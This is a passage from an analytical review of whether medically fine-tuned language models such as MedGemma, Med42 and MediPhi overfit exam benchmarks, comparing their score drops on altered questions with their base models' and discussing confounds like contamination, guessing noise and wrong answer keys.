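ReAcc mixes a model's general accuracy with its sensitivity to changes. The study's detailed results allow a cleaner comparison, one alteration at a time. Each cell below shows the starting model's drop, then the tuned model's, with the tuned model's excess drop in brackets. A negative drop means the score rose.

| Version | Llama-3-8B / Med42-8B | Phi-3.5-mini / MediPhi | Gemma-3-4B / MedGemma-4B |
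|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 65.6% / 65.4% | 64.2% / 62.6% | 55.6% / 64.6% |
| Correct option at D | 2.7 / 1.1 (−1.6) | −0.2 / 4.7 (+4.9) | 2.8 / 4.5 (+1.7) |
| Roman numerals | 1.0 / −0.1 (−1.1) | −1.0 / −0.7 (+0.3) | −0.4 / 1.1 (+1.5) |
| No letters | 4.9 / 3.4 (−1.5) | 9.9 / 6.2 (−3.7) | 2.1 / 4.5 (+2.4) |
| Pick the wrong options | 34.4 / 17.9 (−16.5) | 21.9 / 15.4 (−6.5) | 16.0 / 23.9 (+7.9) |
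| "None" is correct | 35.5 / 36.0 (+0.5) | 28.2 / 37.5 (+9.3) | 40.6 / 58.7 (+18.1) |
| Open answer | −5.0 / −6.6 (−1.6) | −8.9 / −9.5 (−0.6) | −11.9 / −5.3 (+6.6) |

Excess drops of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. If we set those aside, Med42 differs clearly from its starting model only in being much better at picking out the wrong options. MediPhi drops more than its starting model on two versions and less on two others. MedGemma drops more than its starting model on all six versions, and three of those excess drops are too large to dismiss as chance.

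MediPhi's extra loss when the correct option moves to D might come from training on exam questions. D is the least common correct position in the training splits of both MedQA (23.4%) and MedMCQA (21.3%), so a model trained on them could learn to favour the other letters slightly. But the imbalance in MedQA is very small, and MedGemma and Med42 show no clear effect of this kind.

The row of original accuracies matters more for the question of overfitting, because two of the three tuned models did not improve on the original questions. Med42 scored 0.2 points below its starting model, and MediPhi scored 1.6 points below its own. MediPhi's larger loss on "none" questions is a real weakness, but it can't be explained by tuning that inflated the original score.

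### How far MedGemma's gain carried over

MedGemma-4B is the exception, scoring 9.0 points higher than Gemma on the original questions. Its lead was 7.5 points with Roman numerals, 7.3 with the correct option at D and 6.6 without letters, so most of the gain remained after these cosmetic changes. When the model had to produce the answer itself, its lead fell to 2.4 points, about a quarter of the original gain. On "none" questions, it scored 9.1 points lower than Gemma.

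The gain also varied between question sets:

| MedGemma-4B minus Gemma-3-4B | Original | Correct option at D | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | +13.2 | +12.0 | +5.5 |
| MedMCQA | +9.6 | +6.1 | +2.7 |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | +4.2 | +4.0 | −1.1 |

MedGemma gained most on the two sets that have official training splits. Cocchieri and colleagues cite its technical report as an example of developers training on MedQA and MedMCQA. This pattern would be expected if training on those questions had improved MedGemma's exam technique more than its medical knowledge, as in the experiments with models built from Qwen2.5-7B. But Gemma already scored higher on MMLU and on open answers, so it had less room to improve there, which could explain part of the pattern without overfitting.

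Other evidence suggests that the gain from medical tuning is real. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared the same two models on unaltered questions. MedGemma correctly answered 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, while Gemma correctly answered 144 that MedGemma got wrong, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Unreadable answers don't explain MedGemma's lead either, because the scoring program could read all of Gemma's answers and all but about 0.5% of MedGemma's.

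Google's tests of the larger versions are evidence against overfitting. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives results on AgentClinic, which turns cases into simulated consultations. MedGemma-27B beat Gemma 3 27B by 5.5 points on cases from MedQA (56.2% against 50.7%) and by 10.8 points on cases from hospital records (46.0% against 35.2%). The report labels the hospital cases as unlike the training data. If tuning had mainly fitted the model to MedQA, its lead should have been larger on the MedQA cases. These are the developer's own figures, and tuning may have affected the 27B model differently from the 4B model.

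### Withholding the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the two medically tuned models they tested lost more accuracy than the other ten when the answer options were withheld. They tested the 12 models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (303 USMLE-style practice questions posted since 2022), first with the options and then without them, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the open answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B, the medically tuned models, lost 40.0 and 37.6 points, while the others lost between 23.9 and 36.8.

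The researchers take this as a sign that models trained on medical data rely more on the answer options than general models do. But they didn't test ordinary Gemma 3, so they can't separate the effect of medical tuning from a weakness of the Gemma family. The ranking also depends on how the loss is measured. As a share of its multiple-choice score, MedGemma-4B kept 49% without the options, and Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, kept 48%.

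There is a more serious problem. Cocchieri and colleagues also tested MedGemma-4B on MedQA with and without options, and got the opposite result:

| MedGemma-4B on MedQA | With options | Open answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocchieri and colleagues | 65.7% | 73.0% | −7.3 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 85.5% | 43.1% | 42.4 |

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap in the open answers. In Cocchieri and colleagues' study, the judging model matched each answer to the listed options, so a vague answer could still count if it was closest to the right one. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge compared each answer with the key. Cocchieri and colleagues also rewrote each question's final sentence to make sense without options and removed questions where this was impossible, including more than a quarter of those from MedMCQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions and left the wording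 unchanged.

The 20-point difference arose with the answer options present, so the scoring of open answers can't explain it. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran most models through one large provider but the two MedGemma models through another company's service, which may have used different settings or a different version of the model. Until someone explains the difference, the 40-point drop is an uncertain measure of MedGemma itself.

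Another possible explanation is that the three models with the largest score drops did much less written reasoning when they had no options to work through. The study's cost records show that these three also had the largest falls in token use. MedGemma-4B used about 1,800 tokens per question with the options and about 200 without them, a fall of 89%. Token use also fell by 89% for MedGemma-27B and by 91% for Qwen 3.5 9B, a general-purpose model, compared with 25% to 77% for the other nine models. These counts include the prompts, so they don't measure written reasoning alone.

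Even if MedGemma lost the points because it reasoned less, we would still need to explain why it reasoned less. Medical tuning could have taught it to answer open questions briefly, which would be a kind of format dependence. But medical tuning isn't the only cause of such behaviour, since Qwen 3.5 9B isn't a medical model and lost 36.8 points. According to the study, Qwen's reasoning mode was on for the multiple-choice test.

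The results for each question set are the best sign of overfitting in this study. The table shows the drops of the four models that lost most on MedBullets or overall:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4 | 40.4 | 28.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 35.9 | 41.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.7 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 32.4 | 34.7 |
| Average of all 12 models | 28.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 |

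MedGemma-4B lost nearly 14 points more than average on MedQA, but no more than average on MedBullets. The two sets contain the same kind of question, but developers commonly train on MedQA. MedGemma-4B's multiple-choice score was also 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, the largest gap among the 12 models. If short answers fully explained its large loss on MedQA, MedGemma-4B should have lost unusually many points on MedBullets too.

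The model's score drop on MedBullets is based on only 303 questions, so it has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That margin is too small to explain the difference from MedQA. The contrast between the two tests is much weaker for the 27B model. Without results for Gemma 3, we can't rule out that the exam practice came from Google's general training rather than the medical tuning.

### Answering without the question

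Both studies also showed models the answer options without the question. Cocchieri and colleagues tested three large general-purpose models this way. Averaged over the three question sets, GPT-5-mini scored 45.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3% and GPT-OSS-120B 41.3%, where guessing would give 25%. On the MMLU subjects, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly above 50%.

The researchers attribute this to superficial patterns in the options, and possibly to some leaked test questions. They add that the models' answers were very unstable, with ReAcc below 10% on every question set. But such low scores were almost inevitable, because one of the versions replaces the correct option with "None of the provided options", and a model that hasn't been shown the question can't determine that the right answer is missing.

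A model might also infer the question from its options. For instance, a list of four antibiotics that includes one unsafe in pregnancy suggests a question about a pregnant patient. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by asking each model to reconstruct the hidden question. The same judge decided whether the reconstruction tested the same thing as the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

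The two results are consistent for GPT-OSS-120B, which both studies tested. It could reconstruct 24.6% of the MedQA questions. If it answered 90% of those correctly from the options alone and guessed on the rest, it would score about 41%, close to the 39.0% that Cocchieri and colleagues observed. So a score well above chance doesn't necessarily come from tricks unrelated to medicine. Still, to reconstruct the right question, a model first has to guess which option is correct, and patterns in the options may help with that.

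Cocchieri and colleagues gave this test only to general-purpose models, so it provides no evidence on whether medical tuning makes a model better at exploiting answer options. Running it on their three pairs would be an easy way to find out.

### Do the models remember the questions?

Nananukul and Kejriwal used reconstruction mainly as an indirect test of memorization. MedGemma-4B reconstructed 15.5% of the questions, the same as GPT-OSS 20B, a general-purpose model with similar multiple-choice accuracy. MedGemma-27B reconstructed 17.9%, compared with 17.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. If MedGemma's score dropped so much because it had memorized whole questions, its reconstruction rates should have been higher than those of comparable models.

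Familiarity with a question did not clearly help models answer it. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it had 1.07 times the odds of answering correctly as those that couldn't, which is compatible with no difference. Across the 12 models, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct than on those it couldn't, and 14.5 points higher when the options were missing, but this may be because easy questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

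Two further checks found almost no sign of memorised text:

- Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions and found none with a distinctive detail that only memory could supply. It judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge. This check is fairly weak because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details.
- The researchers gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked it to continue them word for word. Naming the source made no difference to the average overlap with the real text (22.4 against 22.3 on a scale of 100). Only 14 of 4,320 continuations were nearly verbatim.

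These checks are better at detecting questions memorised in pretraining than answers memorised in SFT, where the loss is computed only on the target answer. A model could therefore learn the right letter for a MedQA question without learning to reproduce the question, and neither check would detect this.

### Contradictory patient histories

A third study reports the worst results for medical tuning, but its evidence is weaker than its wording suggests. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) wrote 240 new items to test how well models handle the way patients talk. They wrote 40 items for each of six kinds of alteration, including irrelevant details, emotional language, events told out of order and patients who contradict the clinical findings.

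The seven models included Qwen3-8B and a version of it that had supervised fine-tuning on medical data. The researchers describe the training mix as 40% HuatuoGPT-Data, a collection of medical conversations and instructions, 40% MedQA, and 20% MedDialog, which contains dialogues between patients and doctors. They don't state which split of MedQA they used. The split matters little for this test, because they wrote new cases, but it would matter a great deal for the model's MedQA score, which they don't report.

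The contradiction results are the most striking. Qwen3-8B judged 33 of the 40 clean cases correctly but got 9 of those wrong after they were altered, a flip rate of 27%. The tuned model judged 28 clean cases correctly and got 14 of those wrong after the alteration, a flip rate of 50%. Shen and colleagues conclude that the tuning "dramatically amplified" an existing weakness.

It is uncertain whether the tuned model really flips more often. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare proportions from small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for 9 of 33 against 14 of 28. If the two models were equally likely to flip, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in nine. Because both models were tested on the same cases, a case-by-case comparison would be more suitable, but it would require each model's result on every case.

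The study reports a p-value of 0.00049 next to the tuned model's flips, but it appears to belong to a different comparison. The tuned model flipped on 12 cases where DeepSeek stayed correct, and if the reverse never happened, the test gives 0.00049. That would show that a small fine-tuned model is less stable than a much larger general-purpose one, but not whether it loses more than the model it was built from. Comparing the tuned model's 14 newly wrong judgements with its 6 newly correct ones gives a p-value of about 0.12.

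Those newly correct judgements almost erase the difference between the two models:

| Contradiction cases, out of 40 | Qwen3-8B | Medically tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when clean | 33 | 28 |
| Became wrong | 9 | 14 |
| Became correct | 2 | 6 |
| Correct when altered | 26 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 27% | 50% |
| Drop | 17.5 points | 20.0 points |

The tuned model's score dropped 2.5 points more than the base model's, a difference of one case. The tuned model was clearly less consistent, but it also scored lower on the clean cases, and that gap accounts for most of its deficit on the altered ones. This pattern looks more like general damage from fine-tuning than an inflated score that falls when the questions are altered.

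The alteration is also hard to interpret. According to the methods section, the clean cases contained no contradictions. But in the published example, the patient in the clean version already claims to have well-controlled diabetes while reporting symptoms that suggest otherwise. The altered version puts the same contradiction in the patient's own chatty words. If a model's answer flips on such a case, the model no longer detected the contradiction once the language became informal. That is a useful finding about patient speech, but it doesn't show that new conflicting information misled the model.

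The study's other comparisons between the two models are also inconclusive. When colloquial language obscured the most urgent problem, Qwen3-8B flipped on 8 of 38 cases and the tuned version on 10 of 34, but chance could easily produce that difference. Changing the patient's age, sex or home produced noticeably different results for 6 of 40 pairs with Qwen3-8B and 13 of 40 with the tuned version, and Fisher's test again gives a p-value of about 0.11. The tuned version did worse in most of the comparisons, which makes some harm from the tuning plausible. But they all involve one fine-tuned model, and a different training mix or a second training run might give different results.

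### A compressed model that seldom flipped

The same study suggests that a low flip rate is not always a sign of robustness. One of its models was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, with each weight stored in four bits to save memory. It flipped on 2 of 38 contradiction cases, while GPT-5 flipped on 9 of 33. But the compressed model did badly at extracting the relevant facts from a patient's story. When the story included irrelevant details, it scored 1.06, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5.

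Shen and colleagues argue that the compressed model rarely flipped because it took in too little of the story to be affected by the alterations. They compare this to advanced cirrhosis, in which liver enzymes can return to normal because few working liver cells are left to release them. The general point is sound, since a model that gives the same answer whatever it reads will never flip. A low flip rate therefore means little unless accuracy is also good.

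But this model is a doubtful example. It judged 37 of the 40 altered contradiction cases correctly, against 38 for DeepSeek and 29 for GPT-5, and a model that had failed to take in the cases would be unlikely to do that well. The extraction scores are also questionable. By the paper's formula, no answer of nine or more tokens could score above 1, yet the reported averages go up to 6.14. The researchers also didn't test the uncompressed Qwen3-32B, so the effect of the compression is unknown, just as MedGemma's drop is hard to interpret without Gemma's.

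### Sixteen models and reworded questions

Unlike these three studies, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of rewording. It tests seven general-purpose and nine medical models of up to eight billion weights. GPT-4o mini rewrote 200 questions in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or putting clinical terms into everyday language, while the answer options stayed the same. After checks by language models and one clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 versions remained.

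In the study, medical tuning did not consistently make models more or less stable. Some medical models were among the most stable of the 16, and some strong general-purpose models did about as well.

The researchers matched models by family and size, which doesn't always give the true starting model. BioMistral-7B, for instance, is again paired with the newer version of Mistral that Dorfner and colleagues used. Qwen 2.5 3B and its medical version have identical accuracy and confidence figures on both question sets, so either the tuning changed almost nothing or the researchers ran the same model twice.

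### How the evidence divides

Only four of these comparisons pair a medical model with its starting model and report enough detail to calculate an excess drop:

| Medical model | Change on original or clean questions | Loss on altered questions, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Med42-8B | −0.2 points | Smaller, mainly when picking out wrong options |
| MediPhi | −1.6 points | Larger for two alterations, smaller for two |
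| MedGemma-4B | +9.0 points | Larger for all six, clearly so for three |
| Qwen3-8B, medically tuned | −12.5 points (contradiction cases) | Larger by one case in 40 |

One model clearly lost more than its starting model, one lost less, and the results for two were unclear. Outside this group, AlphaMed's poor open-ended answers are the strongest case of a loss, but SFT on the same exam questions improved the same starting model in both formats.

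None of these models has been shown to be tuned for a leaderboard. Several were trained on exam questions, including the medical version of Qwen3-8B, which was trained on MedQA, and versions of Med42, which Jeong and colleagues list as trained on exam sets. But a developer who only wanted a better medical model could also train on exam questions. Showing that a developer was pursuing rank would require more evidence, such as records of many versions chosen by their test scores. MedGemma-4B comes closest to the pattern expected from leaderboard tuning, because its gain is largest on MedQA and shrinks when the answer options are removed, but this doesn't show why Google trained it that way.

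The choice of models may also have made overfitting harder to find. Cocchieri and colleagues accepted only medical models with a named developer, a technical report and clear documentation, partly to avoid models trained on test questions. A model built mainly to score well on a leaderboard would be less likely to meet those conditions. None of the four studies of altered questions included OpenBioLLM, whose two versions had the best reported USMLE scores when Dorfner and colleagues examined them in 2024.

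## What besides overfitting can make a score drop larger?

MedGemma-4B's score dropped more than its starting model's on all six alterations. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. The altered questions may be harder, more of the answers may be unreadable to the scoring program, or the tuned model may have had more points to lose. Most of these causes also affect general-purpose models, and researchers can check for each of them.

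### Harder questions and wrong answer keys

Some alterations, such as replacing the correct option with "none of the above", make a question harder for anyone. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns medical exam writers that this option can make examinees judge whether each answer is true or false instead of choosing the best one.

An alteration can also make the answer key wrong. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about what to call an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but if "none of the above" replaces it, a sensible student might choose "an embryo", the stage just before. Bedi and colleagues removed the 32 altered questions that their clinician did not confirm. If they had kept them, a doctor who never made a mistake could have lost up to 32 points.

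Testing the starting model on the same questions doesn't fully solve this problem, because wrong answer keys lower a knowledgeable model's score more. Suppose 10% of the altered questions have a wrong key, and each model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. A model with 90% accuracy would lose nearly 9 points, while one with 60% accuracy would lose about 5. Medical tuning that really improved a model's knowledge could therefore make its score drop more than the starting model's.

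The remedy is to have clinicians review the altered questions. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed 197 questions after edits such as changing a patient's age or making a mild symptom severe. No edit clearly changed the correct answer in the view of both clinicians, but they often disagreed about which questions had become ambiguous. Software that alters questions needs checking too. *perturber* (2026) is a shared catalogue of 68 text alterations. Its developers measured how well each one preserved meaning and found two defects.

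Doctors could also answer both versions of the questions. The drop in their scores would show how much harder the alteration had made the test, at least for people. Bedi and colleagues had no such comparison group.

### Unreadable answers and missed instructions

A model's score can also drop because the scoring program fails to read more of its answers to the altered questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both versions, but the program can't read 2% of its answers to the original questions and 12% of its answers to the altered ones. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the score falls 8 points, from 78.4% to 70.4%, even though the model has lost no medical knowledge.

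The rate of such failures varies between studies. In *ABCD* (2026), about 98% of outputs from most models followed the expected format. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which also asked models to state their confidence, the researchers had to drop 17% of responses on average. The program that extracts the answers may be at fault, rather than the model. Xu and colleagues' program for commercial models looked only for option letters, so it missed PubMedQA's yes, no and maybe answers, and they left PubMedQA out of those models' scores.

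Researchers can check whether unreadable answers made the drop larger by reporting how many there were in each version of the test and comparing accuracy on the rest. *PeruMedQA* (2025), a test based on Peruvian medical exams, reports separately how often models answered in the requested form and how often they were right. It also helps to read some of the failed answers by hand, because a model may be more likely to ramble on questions that are hard for it.

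A model may give a readable answer but fail to follow the instruction. If it answers levothyroxine when asked which drugs the thyroid patient should *not* take, it may have identified the right treatment but missed the "not". Models without medical tuning can make this kind of mistake too. When Xu and colleagues changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning about the acute form.

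One control would use the same instruction with easy content, such as asking which of four words are not fruits. Mistakes there would suggest that the model has trouble following the instruction. Medical tuning can cause that trouble, as it did for the model that kept writing lists, but this doesn't mean that the original exam score was inflated.

### Lucky guesses

Flip rates have their own problem, because a model can flip even when the question is unchanged. The model in the earlier example knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, so about 10 of its 70 correct answers are lucky guesses.

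Now suppose the model answers the same 100 questions again with fresh guesses. It still gets the 60 it knows, but it guesses correctly again on only a quarter of the 10 it got by luck, so 7.5 correct answers become wrong on average. Its flip rate is 7.5 / 70, or 10.7%, although nothing is wrong with its training. A quarter of its 30 wrong answers, also 7.5, become correct, so its accuracy stays at 70%.

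More generally, if k is the share of answers the model knows and n is the number of options:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n

flip rate = (1 − k) × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n) / accuracy

| Answers known | Accuracy | Flip rate on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| 60% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 2.0% |

A less knowledgeable model therefore has a higher flip rate even on unaltered questions. This may partly explain the tuned Qwen model's high flip rate in the contradiction test, since it also judged fewer of the clean cases correctly.

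Real models behave in a similar way. Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, gave three models from 2023 the same 335 questions five times. GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% every time, yet 18 to 29 of its correct answers became wrong from one attempt to the next, a flip rate of 9% to 14% on unaltered questions. GPT-4's flip rate was 4% to 7%.

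Newer models can also be unstable from run to run. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran a set of models twice and found that the number of items that flipped ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a pooled rate of 5.4%.

A model's answers tend to be least stable where it lacks knowledge. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten trials for 82% of the questions it got right, but only 26% of those it got wrong.

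A flip rate therefore needs to be compared with a repeat run of the unaltered questions. If the model in the example flipped 15% of its correct answers after an alteration, that would be only about 4 points above its normal rate of 10.7%. A score drop needs the same comparison when a study keeps only questions that a model first answered correctly, because the model would start at 100% by selection and fall to 89.3% on a repeat of the unaltered questions.

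However, a repeat run can miss some of the guessing. A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses each token, and researchers often set it to zero. The model then nearly always chooses the most likely token, so it tends to repeat its guesses when the question is the same, but a small change in wording can still produce a different guess.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on using software tools, not on medicine. It found that only 0.7% to 2.7% of results ever flipped across exact repeats, but that rewording the requests without changing their meaning caused far more variation. A harmless rewording is therefore a useful second control, like the control questions that Ness and colleagues wrote for MedFuzz.

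### Test questions in the pretraining data

Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, can inflate a model's score on the original questions and so increase the drop. It often happens in pretraining, before any medical tuning, so a medical model can inherit the drop from its starting model. Comparing the two models' drops removes much of this inherited effect, but not the effect of any test questions the medical developer added during fine-tuning.

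In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) investigated contamination with a test called RABBITS. They replaced generic drug names in MedQA and MedMCQA questions with brand names, such as ibuprofen with Advil. Physicians reviewed the altered questions and removed those that no longer made sense, which left 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

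The researchers report losses of 1% to 10%, with an average of 4%, across 23 general-purpose models. In a separate quiz, larger models matched more than 97% of the brand names to the right generic drug, so most of these models knew the names. Some scores for commercial models look doubtful, though, because GPT-3.5 got 97% on the original questions and GPT-4o got only 90%.

Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text, for eight-word sequences from the test questions. They report overlap for 99.2% of MedQA's test questions and 34.1% of MedMCQA's, and suggest that contamination may be one source of the models' fragility.

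The search found wording from the tests in public pretraining data, but it doesn't show that complete questions or their answers appear there. A match could be as trivial as the eight-word stock phrase "which of the following is the most likely". If one such match was enough to count, nearly all of MedQA's formulaic questions would qualify. The search also can't show what most of the tested models were trained on. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the public data as a rough stand-in for text on the internet.

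The pattern of losses doesn't clearly support contamination either. The models generally lost more on MedMCQA, which had much less overlap. OLMo, whose pretraining text did come from Dolma, lost nothing on MedQA and 3 points on MedMCQA. If memorised wording had caused most of the losses, scores should have dropped more on MedQA. Contamination could still explain the pattern, though, because a model may recognise a question of more than 100 words after a drug name changes, while the same change alters a much larger share of a 13-word MedMCQA question.

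Brand names may be harder for models than generic names. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model that has never seen the test could therefore do worse with brand names, even if it can match them to generic names in a quiz.

A more direct check for contamination is to compare models' scores on published and new questions. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in February 2026. They took 50 questions from a 2022 review book and wrote 50 new ones, which they kept private until after the test. Each model answered all 100 in English and in Turkish. Together, the models got 98.4% of the published questions right and 97.0% of the new ones.

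The researchers also ran an equivalence test, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two scores are equal. They had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 5 points as negligible, and the test checks whether the data rule out a larger one. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.1 points lower on the new questions to 1.3 points higher. Both ends are within the 5-point limit, so the two scores count as equivalent (p = 0.014).

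The score on the new questions was 97.0%, so even a perfect score on the published ones would have been only 3 points higher. The test therefore can't rule out that the models had memorised part of the book.

The 97.0% itself is more informative. The models could answer new questions well, so they probably didn't need to remember the old ones to do well on them. The answers to one published question are also evidence against wholesale memorisation. Five of the ten answers gave 22 as the smallest human chromosome, but the book's answer is 21.

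Researchers can also look for contamination by comparing older and newer benchmarks, since older questions have had more time to spread online. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six general benchmarks, including MMLU, with five paraphrases of each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored higher with the original wording than with mixtures of the paraphrases.

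The older benchmarks tended to have more models that lost points this way, but the correlation with release date was only −0.33 and not significant. With six benchmarks, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81, positive or negative, to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. All six came out between 2017 and 2020, so even the newest had years to enter the training data of recent models. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers had not yet checked them by hand, so changes in meaning may explain some of the losses.

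### Higher starting scores

A model that answers more of the original questions correctly can lose more points when the questions are altered. This matters for the most suggestive result in RABBITS. Gallifant and colleagues also tested unnamed fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 that were among the top models on the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard in June 2024. The last column below shows how much of each model's lead over random guessing (25%) disappeared.

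| Model | Generic names | Brand names | Drop (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | 54% | 6 | 17% |
| Fine-tuned 8B, first version | 80% | 66% | 14 | 25% |
| Fine-tuned 8B, second version | 85% | 70% | 15 | 25% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77% | 70% | 7 | 13% |
| Fine-tuned 70B | 75% | 66% | 9 | 18% |

The two fine-tuned 8B models lost more than twice as many points as Llama-3-8B. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that losses like these may help researchers inspect models for overfitting, but the two models' higher starting scores could explain nearly half of the excess drop. If each had lost 17% of its lead, as Llama-3-8B did, it would still have dropped about 10 points.

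The remaining 4 or 5 points may be a sign of overfitting, though with 726 questions that is close to what chance could produce. Most of the improvement also remained when the names changed. The second 8B version led Llama-3-8B by 25 points with generic names and by 16 with brand names.

The fine-tuned 70B model started slightly below Llama-3-70B but dropped 2 points more, so a higher starting score can't explain its larger drop. However, a difference of 2 points could easily be chance.

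No correction for the starting score is perfect. The share of the lead lost is a reasonable measure if an alteration spoils the same proportion of every model's knowledge, which may not be true. We could instead compare the two models only on questions that both answered correctly at first, but that again requires a repeat run, because some of those answers will be lucky guesses.

### Model size and family

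Small models are often easier to confuse. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, irrelevant sentences generally hurt the smaller models more. *QSTN* (2025) describes a similar pattern for survey questions, where larger models gave more stable answers when the prompt changed. Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's size unchanged, so comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model avoids this problem.

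But matching unrelated models by size isn't enough. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested four general-purpose models on 100 items each from PubMedQA, MedQA and a set of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. In one test they added a false health claim to each item, with a warning that the evidence didn't support it. In another they replaced medical terms with everyday language.

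| Model | Original accuracy | Drop with a false claim | Drop with everyday language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0% | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The same kind of false claim lowered Mistral-7B's score by five times as many points as Llama 3.1 8B's, although the two models are similar in size and neither is medically tuned. A higher starting score can't be the reason, because Llama started highest and lost least. The smaller drops may be chance, because in the paper's table the confidence intervals with and without the false claim overlap for every model except Mistral, although the paper describes them as separate.

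A medical model built on Mistral could therefore look badly overfitted next to Llama only because it had inherited this weakness.

### Models too weak to lose much

A small drop can be as misleading as a large one, because a model that guesses on four-option questions will score about 25% before and after almost any alteration. In RABBITS, the small model phi-1.5 scored 32.6% with generic names and 33.3% with brand names. OLMo's stable MedQA score is also weak evidence because it was only 31.2%.

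Some weak models also give very consistent answers. Six of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, probably because they always chose the same option number. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion weights (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger models (0.79).

Two older medical models in the study by Xu and colleagues show that a weak model can be either stable or erratic. After edits that removed or changed important information, BioMistral-7B changed only 1% of its answers and Meditron-7B changed 44%. But when the researchers corrupted the models' written reasoning, BioMistral's accuracy stayed at 38% and Meditron's fell only from 24% to 21%. Meditron was already doing no better than guessing, so even very unstable answers could lower its accuracy by only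 a few points.

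## How could the size of the drop be used to flag an overfitted model?

Many causes of a large drop other than overfitting, such as harder questions or weaknesses from pretraining, affect a medical model and its starting model alike. These causes affect the excess drop much less, so it is a better basis for a test than the raw drops that Cai and colleagues thought might reveal leaked questions.

### The excess drop as a difference between two gains

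If O is a model's accuracy on the original questions and A is its accuracy on the altered ones, then:

excess drop = (O_tuned − A_tuned) − (O_start − A_start)

Rearranging the same four numbers gives:

excess drop = (O_tuned − O_start) − (A_tuned − A_start)

The excess drop equals the tuned model's gain on the original questions minus its gain on the altered ones. If tuning adds 10 points to both scores, the excess drop is zero. If it adds 10 points to the original score and 4 to the altered score, the excess drop is 6 points, which is the part of the gain that did not carry over to the altered questions.

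Chance can also produce an excess drop, so the test needs a margin of error. For each model, let n be the number of questions, b the number of answers that change from right to wrong, and c the number that change from wrong to right. Then:

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Only questions whose result changes count towards b and c. Most results stay the same, so this standard error is smaller than it would be if the original and altered questions were two unrelated tests.

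Here is an invented case with 1,273 questions, the size of MedQA's test split:

| | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Altered accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Right to wrong (b) | 140 | 210 |
| Wrong to right (c) | 64 | 57 |
| Drop | 6.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Standard error | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

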